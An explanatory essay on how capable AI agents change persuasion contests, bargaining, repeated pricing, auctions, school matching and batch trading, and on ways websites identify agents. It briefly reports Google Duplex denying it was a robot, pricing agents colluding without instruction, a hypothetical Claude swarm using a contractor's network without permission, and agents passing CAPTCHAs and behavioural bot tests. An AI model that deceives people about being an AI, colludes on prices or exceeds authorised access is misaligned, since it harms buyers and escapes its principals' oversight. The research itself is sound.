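Juries, grant panels and referendums rely on better arguments tending to win. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of people of varying skill. In four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a policy stance from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted about 14 minutes.

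The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. Many of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions of practice and feedback built around the AI that had beaten them, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

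In the fourth experiment, an AI and canvassers from a fundraising company asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

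This is a problem for mechanisms meant to find the truth, because a participant who can produce more claims gains an advantage whether or not its case is good. The evidence is indirect, though. Each person in these experiments heard from one persuader, while a grant panel or an electorate hears from rivals who can correct each other. Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't test whether people made worse decisions.

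When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. A panel that votes the same afternoon is therefore much more exposed to the AI's influence than an electorate that votes the following year.

### Bargaining between agents

Bargaining lets people find trades that benefit both sides and determines how they split the benefit. Better agents can help people find these trades while turning the split into a contest of capability. The most direct evidence comes from Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 with 69 employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent based on that interview then traded for them on Slack. Each person had a $100 budget, and nobody could intervene once trading began.

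Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Participants learned which market was real only after completing a survey about the results. The real market was one of the two all-Opus ones. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the actual goods.

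In the two mixed markets, users with the weaker agent, Haiku, did worse than users with Opus. The 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other went for $3.64 more on average when Opus was selling, a substantial difference given that the average price across all four markets was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Buyers with Haiku paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 for buyers with Opus.

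Participants did not notice any of this. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Somebody whose agent sells a bike for $38 normally never finds out that another agent would have got $65, so operators can't rely on complaints to reveal the problem.

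Project Deal was a pilot with volunteers from one company, who traded with colleagues in a friendly setting. Anthropic sells both models, so it has an interest in showing that the stronger one is worth having. Everyone in the real market had Opus, so nobody traded goods at the worse prices. Because nobody bargained for themselves, the trial can't show whether a weak agent is better or worse than no agent.

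Hadfield and Koh describe a further risk of letting principals choose how tough their agents are. Suppose a trade would create $100 of benefit. Each side gains by sending an agent that refuses any share below $60, as long as the other side's agent is more flexible. If both sides do this, the trade fails and the $100 is lost. But in Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices or its chance of selling, although Anthropic notes that another study found stronger effects from instructions.

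### Repeated pricing

Pricing agents can harm buyers even when all the sellers have equally good ones. Suppose two sellers could together earn $100 a day by keeping prices high, or $50 each. A seller who undercuts the other takes nearly the whole $100 for one day, after which the rival cuts its price too and neither earns anything. If a dollar tomorrow is worth *δ* dollars today, keeping prices high is worth

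50 + 50*δ* + 50*δ*² + … = 50/(1 − *δ*).

Keeping prices high is worth at least as much as the $100 from undercutting when *δ*, the present value of a dollar received one period later, is ½ or more. When software checks rivals' prices every minute, undercutting is profitable for only a minute instead of a day. A dollar a minute from now is worth almost exactly a dollar today, so *δ* is close to 1 and high prices are easy to sustain.

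Learning algorithms can reach prices above the competitive level in repeated games without any agreement between their owners. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues as the classic demonstration. They also cite a 2024 study by Fish and colleagues that used large language models, so the result doesn't depend on the older kind of pricing program. Field evidence also comes from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017.

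Researchers disagree about why the algorithms collude. One explanation is the punishment described above. Another, which Hadfield and Koh attribute to Abada and Lambin, is that the algorithms stop experimenting too early to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. When they are forced to explore more, prices move back towards the competitive level. More capable agents may therefore collude less if poor learning is the main cause, but more if punishment is.

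Giving every seller an equally strong agent would not solve this problem and might make it worse. Stronger agents for buyers could help, since a buyer who compares every offer gives each seller more reason to undercut the others.

### Strong agents and weak agents

In several of these mechanisms, the gap between two agents matters as much as the gap between an agent and a person. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters are now about level, while general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. Some specialised systems also use paywalled data. A class-based rule that handicapped AI forecasters would treat a student using an ordinary chatbot the same as a fund using a specialised system, although only the fund is likely to be beating the market.

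Detection can widen this gap. In Zhang and colleagues' study, commercial agents with simple instructions failed the tests every time, while the expensive custom-built agent passed. A survey platform that relied on those tests would exclude ordinary people's agents but admit a well-funded attacker's.

Equal access to the same agent might not remove the problem either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company supplying persuasive AI to both sides of a dispute could decide which positions the AI will argue for. The supplier would then have the advantage, and a rule based only on the participants would not account for it.

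| Mechanism | What it relies on | Effect of capable agents | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets and forecasting contests | Correct information | Better forecasts, but weaker traders lose money | Good for accuracy, weak for trading profits |
| Very small markets | Forecasts that cost less than the reward | Probably makes them viable | Forecasts are cheap, but the markets themselves lack a direct test |
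| Price arbitrage | Traders who find price differences | More consistent prices, with little public gain from extra speed | Mostly theory |
| Work that is cheap to check | Correct results | More useful work, as long as checking keeps up | Mostly theory |
| Online surveys | One person per response | A few fake respondents can change a close result | Strong that agents can pass, moderate on how many do |
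| Public comments | One person per comment | Fake comments become harder to spot | Older fraud without language models, plus inference from surveys |
| Written applications | Effort that costs good candidates less | Tailored writing loses much of its value | Strong for small coding jobs on one platform, simulated for who gets hired |
| Contests of persuasion | Better arguments tending to win | Advantage to whoever produces the most claims | Strong for conversations with one persuader, indirect for votes and panels |
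| Bargaining | Similar bargaining skill on both sides | Easy trading, with better terms for the stronger agent | One randomised pilot with 69 volunteers |
| Repeated pricing | Sellers undercutting each other | Prices can stay above the competitive level | Good in simulations, limited in real markets |

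## Uniform rules that reduce what a capability advantage earns

Uniform levelling rules reduce what participants gain from strategic skill or speed, so a designer can use them to narrow some of these gaps without finding out which participants are AI agents. Economists developed the best-known examples for contests between people, or between people and fast but simple trading programs. Evidence on how language models behave under these rules is recent and limited.

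### Strategic skill

A mechanism is strategy-proof if nobody can ever do better by misreporting what they want. Suppose a participant's true preferences are *P* and everybody else's reports are *R*. Write *f*(*P*, *R*) for what she gets if she reports honestly, and *f*(*P*′, *R*) for what she gets if she sends some other report *P*′. The mechanism is strategy-proof if, for every participant,

*f*(*P*, *R*) is at least as good for her as *f*(*P*′, *R*), for all *P*′ and all *R*.

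Because the condition covers every *R*, she doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do. The auction for advertising slots has this property. Even after studying that auction for a year, an AI agent would find no better bid than an honest one, which a person can make without studying it.

Until 2005, Boston's public schools used a procedure without this property, which economists call the Boston mechanism. It placed more than 75,000 students between 1999 and 2005. Each family ranks schools, and each school has a priority order over students, which in Boston depended mainly on siblings, walking distance and a lottery number. In the first round, each school considers only the students who ranked it first and gives them final seats in priority order. In the second round, schools with seats left consider the students who ranked them second, and so on. A student who misses her first choice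 may find her second choice already filled by students who ranked it first.

Deferred acceptance, the procedure that replaced it, also starts with everyone applying to their first choice, but schools admit students only provisionally. A rejected student applies to her next choice, which compares her with the students it has already admitted and keeps those with the highest priority. The process ends when no school rejects anyone.

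Suppose three students all prefer school A, then B, then C, and each school has one seat. Student 3 has top priority at A, and student 2 has top priority at B. If everyone is honest under the Boston mechanism, all three apply to A and student 3 gets in. Students 1 and 2 then apply to B, which admits student 2, and student 1 ends up at C.

Student 1 can do better by ranking B first. She is then the only applicant to B in the first round, so she gets its seat for good. Student 2 applies to A, loses to student 3, finds B full and goes to C. Student 2 could have kept her seat at B by ranking it first, but only if she had understood how the rounds work.

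The same strategy fails under deferred acceptance. Student 1 holds B's seat for one round, until A rejects student 2. Student 2 then applies to B, which prefers her and rejects student 1. Student 1 applies to A, which keeps student 3, and she ends up at C.

| Procedure | Student 1's ranking | Student 1 gets | Student 2 gets | Student 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston mechanism | Honest (A, B, C) | C | B | A |
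| Boston mechanism | Strategic (B, A, C) | B | C | A |
| Deferred acceptance | Honest (A, B, C) | C | B | A |
| Deferred acceptance | Strategic (B, A, C) | C | B | A |

*Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) found that some Boston parents paid close attention to how many seats each school had, while others apparently didn't. Nearly 20 per cent of students listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and 27 per cent of those students got none of the schools they listed. The district's guide advised parents to consider less popular schools if they wanted a better chance of getting their "first choice". A group of about 180 well-informed parents met regularly to discuss such tactics.

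Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, modelled the Boston mechanism with sincere families, who always rank schools honestly, and sophisticated families, who choose the ranking that serves them best. They proved that the mechanism's equilibria are the same as if sincere students had lower priority than sophisticated ones at every school except their first choice. In the equilibrium that suits them best, sophisticated families do at least as well as they would under deferred acceptance. This may explain why the leader of the parents' group opposed the change and instead asked the district to give parents better information.

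There would still be a case for deferred acceptance if all families had equally skilled AI advisers. Pathak and Sönmez show that when a sincere family becomes sophisticated under the Boston mechanism, it ends up at least as well off, while the families that were already sophisticated end up no better off. Once everyone is sophisticated, no family does better in any equilibrium of the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance, where families can simply list their true preferences without buying or instructing an adviser.

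Deferred acceptance does not help every sincere family. The Boston mechanism favours a student who honestly ranks an unpopular school first over one who honestly ranks it second, and she loses that advantage under deferred acceptance. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) studied sincere and sophisticated students in large random markets where many students share the same priority. It found that both groups include many students who prefer the Boston mechanism and many who prefer deferred acceptance. The theory therefore supports the claim that deferred acceptance removes the reward for gaming, but not that it makes honest families better off as a group. Deferred acceptance can also be inefficient, because it can leave two students who would each prefer the other's seat.

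A strategy-proof rule also helps only people who report their preferences truthfully. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that people in laboratory experiments sometimes misreport even when honesty is their best strategy. They may not realise this, or may not trust the organiser. An AI adviser could help, and a cheap one would be about as useful as an expensive one, since the right advice is always to tell the truth.

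Deferred acceptance makes it safe to report preferences honestly only for the side that applies. This was enough in Boston, where schools had fixed priorities and did not choose their students. When schools do choose, no procedure that reliably produces stable matches is strategy-proof for them. In a job market where employers also use AI agents, employers would still have a reason to misreport their preferences, even though applicants could safely be honest.

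### Speed

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive. Suppose a dealer is offering a share for $100.00 when news raises its value to $100.10. The first trader to respond buys it and makes 10 cents, and the next gets nothing. A trader who is faster by a few microseconds can therefore take the whole profit, so firms keep spending money to be slightly faster than one another.

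Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then matches them all at a single price. Arriving first within the interval earns nothing, so if several traders see the news during it, they have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards $100.10.

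Suppose one trader is faster than another by *d*, and each interval lasts *T*. Assume for simplicity that the faster one reacts instantly. If the news arrives early in the interval, both get their orders in before it closes. The faster trader has the batch to herself only if the news arrives in the last *d* of the interval. If news is equally likely at any moment, the chance of this is

*d*/*T*, as long as *d* is smaller than *T*.

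If a market runs an auction every 100 milliseconds instead of trading continuously, a trader's lead of 100 microseconds matters for only about 0.1 per cent of news, rather than every time.

By the same formula, an interval designed for trading firms would do little for a person competing with an AI agent. Suppose the agent takes one second to read and act on a news report and the person takes ten. With batches every tenth of a second, the agent's nine-second lead lets it trade in about 90 of them before the person places an order. For that lead to matter for only 1 per cent of news reports, the exchange would need intervals of 900 seconds, or fifteen minutes.

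Long intervals have drawbacks. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) points out that everyone must wait for the batch to clear, including traders harmed by delay, and that traders don't know whether their orders will go through. If orders arrive evenly, the average wait is half the interval, or seven and a half minutes for a fifteen-minute batch. That wait might matter to a firm covering a sudden risk, though a saver buying shares for retirement would hardly notice it.

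The benefit of stopping the race between fast firms is small per trade but adds up. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites an estimate by Aquilina and colleagues that such races make up about 20 per cent of trading volume in the shares of the FTSE 100, the London index of large companies, and cost about half a basis point, or £5 on every £100,000 traded. It also cites an explanation for why established exchanges have not switched, which is that they make money by renting out faster connections and switching would make the extra speed worthless.

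Some venues have adopted versions of the idea anyway. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the exchange operator Cboe Europe runs periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, and the US exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. European regulators reported in April 2026 that continuous trading on public order books had declined since 2022 and that batch auctions were among the venues that had gained business.

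Batching can work on a human timescale when participants don't need an immediate answer. Feeding America, a US charity, distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks. Until 2005 it offered each truckload to the food bank at the top of a queue, and it once offered potatoes to an Idaho food bank that already had a warehouse full of them. Food banks now bid for truckloads in an artificial currency called shares. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, describes how the committee he served on designed the auctions.

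The committee worried that large food banks could assign an employee to watch a continuous auction and bid at the last second, which a food bank with a few staff could not do. It chose sealed bids instead, with deadlines at noon and 4 p.m., and required Feeding America to post the food at least two hours ahead. A bid sent at 11 a.m. counts as much as one sent a second before noon, so the dedicated employee gains nothing by waiting. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reports that the auctions still run twice a day.

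The new system seems to have worked well overall. Altmann, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, estimates that replacing the old queue with it helped food banks as much as a 32.7 per cent increase in food would have. Most of the gain comes from allocating food in batches rather than one load after another. He didn't compare the new system with a continuous auction, so we can't tell from his estimate how much sealed bids helped small food banks.

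Some parts of the design also treat food banks differently from one another. Each food bank's budget depends on how many poor people live in its area, and only food banks below the median on this measure can buy on credit. Feeding America can apply these rules because it knows all its members and has data on the areas they serve. An open website that copied the sealed bids would remove the advantage of speed, but it would have no comparable basis for setting budgets.

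### Auction formats and learning bidders

Feeding America's auctions are first-price, so the winner pays her own bid. Prendergast argued for a second-price auction, in which she pays the runner-up's bid, because it would leave less room for strategy. The other committee members thought it more important that everyone could understand "you pay what you bid". In a first-price auction, a bidder who bids her full value gains nothing by winning, so bidders have to guess how low they can bid and still win. The committee removed the reward for quick bidding but kept some reward for clever bidding to get the simplicity that Buterin also wants.

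The choice may matter more when the bidders are learning algorithms. The main worry then is that bidders as a group will learn to pay the seller very little. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulates two bidders who each value an item at 1 and compete for it repeatedly. Both use Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps updating its estimate of the payoff from each possible bid, usually picks the best one, and sometimes tries another. The paper reports 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each.

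In second-price auctions, the algorithms learned to bid competitively, close to the full value of 1. In first-price auctions, their bids settled at an average of 0.24, so the bidders kept about three-quarters of the value that would have gone to the seller under competition. Nobody had programmed them to collude, and they had no memory of past auctions, so they could not punish a rival for bidding higher.

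Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations and traced most of the difference to what happens after one algorithm outbids the other. Suppose both are bidding 0.20 and one tries 0.40. The other no longer wins at 0.20, so it starts trying other bids. In a first-price auction, the winner learns that it would earn more by winning with a lower bid, so it lowers its bid towards its rival's, and the two often meet again at a low price. In a second-price auction, the winner's payment doesn't depend on its own bid, so it gains nothing by bidding less.

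Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won also restored competition in first-price auctions. Without this information, an algorithm learns only about the bid it made, and it may continue to overestimate the value of a low bid that used to win. The disclosure lets it calculate what every possible bid would have earned, which shows that the old one would now lose. Google introduced the same disclosure in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions to the first-price format.

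Both remedies are uniform rules, so the seller doesn't need to know who is using an algorithm. However, they may not work on more capable agents. In the theory of repeated games, knowing more about rivals' bids makes it easier to detect and punish a bidder who deviates from collusion, so the disclosure that made simple learners compete could help sophisticated ones collude. Banchio and Skrzypacz also note that if bidders see only who won, they should find it easier to keep taking turns winning in second-price auctions than in first-price ones.

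Other research suggests that the details of the bidders matter as much as the rule. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) links the low bids to specific versions of Q-learning. With language models, the result can also depend on the prompts, which the participants write, not the market's operator. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises experiments in which sellers' agents charged more than the competitive price under two prompts, neither of which told them to collude. Prices were considerably higher when the prompt stressed long-run profit than when it mentioned that lower prices sell more.

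### A simulated market with Claude agents

*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should design markets together with the AI agents that trade in them, and illustrates the point with a simulation comparing continuous trading with batch clearing. Participants traded for 12 days on up to 60 contracts about whether a dataset would be released in time. Ten principals had strong agents, ten had weak ones, and ten slow traders acted for themselves in only 30 per cent of the trading steps. Under continuous trading, the agents always acted before the slow traders within each step, while under batch clearing everyone in a step traded at the same price.

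In the main version, all the participants were simple formulas. Across 40 simulated worlds, batch clearing changed the slow traders' average result from a loss of 3.4 to a profit of 9.2, in the simulation's own units. It also brought prices closer to the best estimate possible from all the evidence. Without the slow traders, the two rules gave the same results.

They then replaced the formulas for reading news with two Claude models, Sonnet as the strong reader and Haiku 4.5 as the weak one. Each model read news items about 180 contracts in six worlds and estimated the chance of release on each day. The researchers replayed the same estimates under both trading rules. Batch clearing now slightly lowered the slow traders' profit, by 0.83 ± 0.63, instead of raising it by a large amount, although the market as a whole still did better.

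Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude's more moderate estimates. The formula-based agents moved prices a long way before the slow traders could act, which put those traders at a large disadvantage that the batch rule could remove. The Claude agents did not gain a large advantage over the slow traders. On this reading, batch clearing still stops agents from profiting by acting first, but the benefit to slow traders depends on how aggressively the agents trade.

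The simulation also varied how the market paid the monitor, a program that searched for news and posted it. The market paid either for every report or only for new evidence. Paying for every report rewarded the monitor for posting the same fact many times. In the 40 formula-based worlds, the market settled 2.22 contracts wrongly per world when it paid for every report, compared with 0.80 when it paid only for new evidence.

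Paying the monitor only for new evidence, the rule that produced better evidence, also widened the gap between the strong and weak Claude agents. Under that rule, Sonnet's principals made 12.5 ± 2.6 more than Haiku's. When the monitor was paid for every report, the difference was 2.9 ± 3.9, which could easily be zero. An operator who cared only about equality might pay for every report, but that would narrow the gap by making the market less reliable.

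It isn't clear why the gap shrank. The researchers had assumed that a weak agent would mistake repeated reports for independent evidence, but repetition barely changed the accuracy of either model's forecasts. They also describe the Claude results as a pilot, because six worlds give very uncertain estimates. No people took part. Formulas still controlled the slow traders, and templates generated the news. The study is useful mainly as a warning that a levelling rule may work on simple agents but have no effect, or a slight opposite effect, on the language models people use.

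### What one rule for all cannot level

Batch auctions give two traders the same chance to act on news that both have seen and understood. They don't help a trader who has missed the news or can't work out what it means. Strategy-proof auctions have a similar limit, because the guarantee that honest bidding is best assumes that bidders know what the item is worth to them.

Suppose a second-price auction with a $10 minimum price sells an item that is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing to whoever buys it. An agent knows which, while a person knows only the odds and bids the item's average value, $50. If the item is valuable, the agent bids $100 and wins, paying $50. If it is worthless, the agent stays out, and the person wins and pays $10. Although the same rule applies to both, the agent gains $25 on average and the person loses $5, so she would do better not to take part.

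The purpose test suggests that a designer should often leave this advantage alone. But an operator who does so should not describe the market as level just because nobody can gain from bidding tricks or speed.

A participant may also get more value from the item, as the agent did in the auction for advertising slots. Strategy-proofness meant the person lost nothing by being honest, but it didn't give her a share of the slots.

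Agents acting for people also have to know what their principals want. In Project Swap, an Anthropic experiment reported by Chen and colleagues, AI agents traded books on behalf of 201 people. Measured by the participants' own rankings, the trades scored 0.55 out of an attainable 0.89, and 85 per cent of the shortfall came from agents representing people's preferences imprecisely. A strategy-proof rule makes it safe for an agent to report its principal's preferences, but an agent that has misunderstood them will honestly report the wrong ones. People whose agents ask them better questions will therefore still do better under such a rule.

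It is difficult to reduce a stronger agent's advantage in open-ended bargaining because there is no fixed list of possible reports for a rule to work on. An agent can threaten to leave, invent a rival offer, or ask for extra items. A designer can replace haggling with a fixed price that each side may accept or refuse. If Anthropic had fixed the price of the folding bike in Project Deal at $50, the bike would have sold for $50 or not at all, whichever model was selling it. However, if a seller would accept $20 and a buyer would pay $40, a fixed price of $50 prevents a trade that would have benefited both. Whoever sets the price can also favour buyers or sellers.

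Finally, one party may control many identities. Suppose ten students with equal priority enter a lottery for the last seat at a school, so each has a 10 per cent chance. If one family registers its child under ten different names, it holds 10 of the 19 entries and its chance rises to about 53 per cent. This works even if every entry ranks the schools honestly and deferred acceptance processes them correctly. A bidder can also gain by bidding under false names in some second-price auctions for several items.

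Batch auctions are less exposed to order splitting when they allocate trades in proportion to order size. Ten orders for 100 shares then receive the same total as one order for 1,000, so a trader gains nothing by splitting. Rules that give each participant a lottery ticket or a budget don't have this protection. Feeding America can use them because it knows its 210 members, and a school district can because it can check that a child exists. An open website usually can do neither, so it needs some other evidence about who is behind each account.

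## Identifying AI agents

A website can learn that an account belongs to an AI agent in three ways: the agent discloses it, the agent's requests carry a signed identifier, or the site infers it from the account's behavior. A class-based rule needs at least one of these methods to keep working when someone has a reason to make it fail.

### Disclosure

*The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2021) proposed that any autonomous AI should have to identify itself as an AI whenever a person or another machine asks. Its motivating example was Google Duplex, which makes phone calls to book appointments and puts "um" and "uh" into its speech. When the New York Times tested it in 2019, Duplex claimed Irish heritage and denied being a robot.

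A spoken answer is easy to fake, so the proposal is for a cryptographic token that marks the agent as artificial and contains a product identifier. If the agent learns from its surroundings, the token would also contain a fingerprint of its ownership and training history, because its behavior becomes hard to predict from the product alone. Stanford HAI left several difficult cases open, such as whether a customer is talking to an agent when a customer-service worker types a few words and a language model turns them into polished prose.

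Two existing laws require some disclosure. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to design them so that people who deal with one directly know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. A later EU law postponed other parts of the Act, but the delays reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) concern high-risk systems, so the disclosure duty should be in force at the end of 2026. Since July 2019, California has banned the use of bots to mislead people online in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

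Both laws are about deceiving people, so they leave out much of what agents do in mechanisms. An agent that enters 200 bids in an online auction interacts only with the auction's software. Article 50(1) probably doesn't cover this, and California's law doesn't either, because the agent isn't trying to persuade anyone. An agent that messages voters about a referendum is much closer to what the legislators had in mind.

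Disclosure also gives very little information. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a person may know they are dealing with an AI system but not which one, or whom to contact if it causes harm.

### Agent IDs

Chan and colleagues propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one chat session: a user together with a history of interaction. The ID consists of a unique string and some information attached to it, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance and incident records. They suggest that the company running the system include three things:

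- a system card, which is a document describing the system and how it performed in tests
- a database of past incidents involving the system
- the IDs of any instances that created this one, or that it created.

The ID could also name the user, but they think this may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

The links between instances are useful when an agent divides its work. Suppose someone tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and it creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make the calls. Each sub-agent gives its ID to the telephone service. When victims complain, the police can follow the links back to the original agent and the person who started it. This fails if the scammer runs their own model or uses a company that doesn't issue IDs, so the telephone service would have to refuse callers without an ID.

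An ID is only useful if it is hard to fake. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the website, forge one in a reputable company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, digital signatures protect against forgery, and tying the ID to the agent's specific messages makes it harder to use with another agent. None of these measures guarantees that the information in the ID is correct. For example, Chan and colleagues observe that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

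*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company that can be held accountable for it. The link doesn't have to be public. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a recent design of this kind from a workshop in August. An agent's principal registers it with a third party, which issues the agent a pseudonymous identifier. Like a number plate, the identifier reveals almost nothing to a stranger, but the registry can trace it to the principal if the agent causes harm.

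The registry would also hold a profile listing the models behind the agent, its principal, what it may do, and who authorized it to do so. A shop selling a $10 book could ignore all of this, while a bank could ask for the principal's name before letting the agent transfer a large sum.

US work on agent identity still consists mostly of proposals and voluntary protocols. Hadfield and colleagues report that many standards are in development but that the efforts "remain early-stage". They think their scheme could begin with companies adopting existing and proposed standards, without new legislation or a new government body. Some companies already use a protocol that lets an agent sign its requests to websites.

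### How a website checks a signed request

Most bots that identify themselves today do so through their IP address or through a line of text naming their software. Anyone can copy the text, and cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out a more reliable method, known as Web Bot Auth. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. The method has five steps:

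1. The agent's operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a web address it controls.
2. When the agent requests a page, it uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers at least the website's domain or the page's full address. The agent sends it along with the web address where the public key can be found.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it has already saved.
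4. The website checks the signature against the public key. The check fails if someone without the private key produced the signature, or if anyone changed the signed parts of the request on the way.
5. If the check succeeds, the website applies its own policy to that web address, such as allowing, limiting or blocking its requests.

Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* shows a real request from OpenAI's agent, which gives its address as chatgpt.com. The request also includes a creation time and an expiry time exactly one hour later. Someone who intercepts a signed request could send it again, and Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation recommends short expiry times to make this less likely.

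A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's private key signed the request, but not that the operator is honest or that anyone authorised the agent's actions. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its web address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this, because they designed the protocol for "honest clients" that want websites to recognise them. Signing is optional, so an unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent whose operator chose not to sign.

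The address identifies the operator but not its users, which is a further problem for mechanisms that count participants. If a website receives 1,000 signed votes from chatgpt.com, the signatures show that they all came through OpenAI's service, but not whether they came from 1,000 people or from one person voting 1,000 times. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body developing the protocol, has explicitly left authenticating end users out of the project. A separate credential, such as a delegation token, would have to show whom each agent is acting for.

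The standard is also running late. According to IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, the IETF approved the project in October 2025 and gave the group until the end of April 2026 to submit an authentication specification. Meunier and Major's document was still a working draft in September. According to slides in IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter*, the group had no clear view of its scope after its first meeting. A related draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a card stating who they are, what their agent is for and how many requests to expect from it.

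### How many agents is one agent?

Even a perfect ID system needs a rule for what gets an ID. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user lets Claude speed up their home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service running on GPT-7, and sends out small Qwen models to examine nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point without permission. By then the Qwen models no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. The Claudes could count as one agent, because they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

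Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which links an agent's action to a human who can answer for it, from thick identity, which groups AI processes that pursue the same stable goals. They argue that thick identity matters because people can't supervise every decision their agents make, so the law will need to give agents themselves a reason to behave. A penalty can do this only if it reaches the right agent. If a website bans one of eighteen copies of an agent, the other seventeen can still finish the job.

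They list six reasons why agents are hard to tell apart:

- One agent can spread its work across a swarm of copies.
- Models from different companies can work together on the same task.
- An agent can change bit by bit, through new weights, instructions and memories, until nothing of the original is left.
- Some agents exist for a few seconds and others for years.
- A copy may include only the model, or also its instructions and its whole conversation so far, so some copies resemble the original more than others.
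- Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its internal workings. Its behaviour can also mislead, because two agents may act alike for different reasons.

Chan and colleagues' definition of an instance avoids most of these puzzles, but it makes the number of instances fairly meaningless. Regenerating a chatbot's answer creates a new instance, so a user who asks for ten new versions creates ten more. They also acknowledge that a user can copy the text of an old session into a new one by hand, which breaks the link between the two. The new session could then start with a clean record even if the old one had a record of incidents.

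A website's operator should decide what to count based on the rule being enforced. If each participant gets one vote, the operator should count principals, so eighteen Claudes working for one person share one vote. To protect the servers, the operator can count requests, regardless of who sent them. A rule of "one agent per applicant" is much harder to apply. A single agent can write fifty grant applications one after another or create fifty copies that write one each, and the reviewers receive the same fifty applications either way.

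Arbel and colleagues' own solution is to count companies, using a new kind called an "A-corp" that AI agents run and publicly identified humans own. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, and its actions would have legal effect only if they carried its digital certificate. They expect the agents in charge to share control only with agents that have the same goals, because others might waste the company's money. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a similar proposal and that Delaware introduced one in July 2026. Since one owner could set up many A-corps, a website would still have to group them by owner to count people.

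### Detection

Websites can also try to detect agents that neither disclose themselves nor sign their requests. The most familiar method is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Chan and colleagues described CAPTCHAs as unreliable in 2025, citing studies from 2020 to 2023, and AI models have improved a great deal since then. Other tests measure behaviour, such as mouse movements or whether an account acts faster than a person could. But an agent can slow down, and Westwood's survey agent could imitate mouse movements. Neither puzzles nor behavioural tests can now reliably separate people from agents whose operators want them to pass as human.

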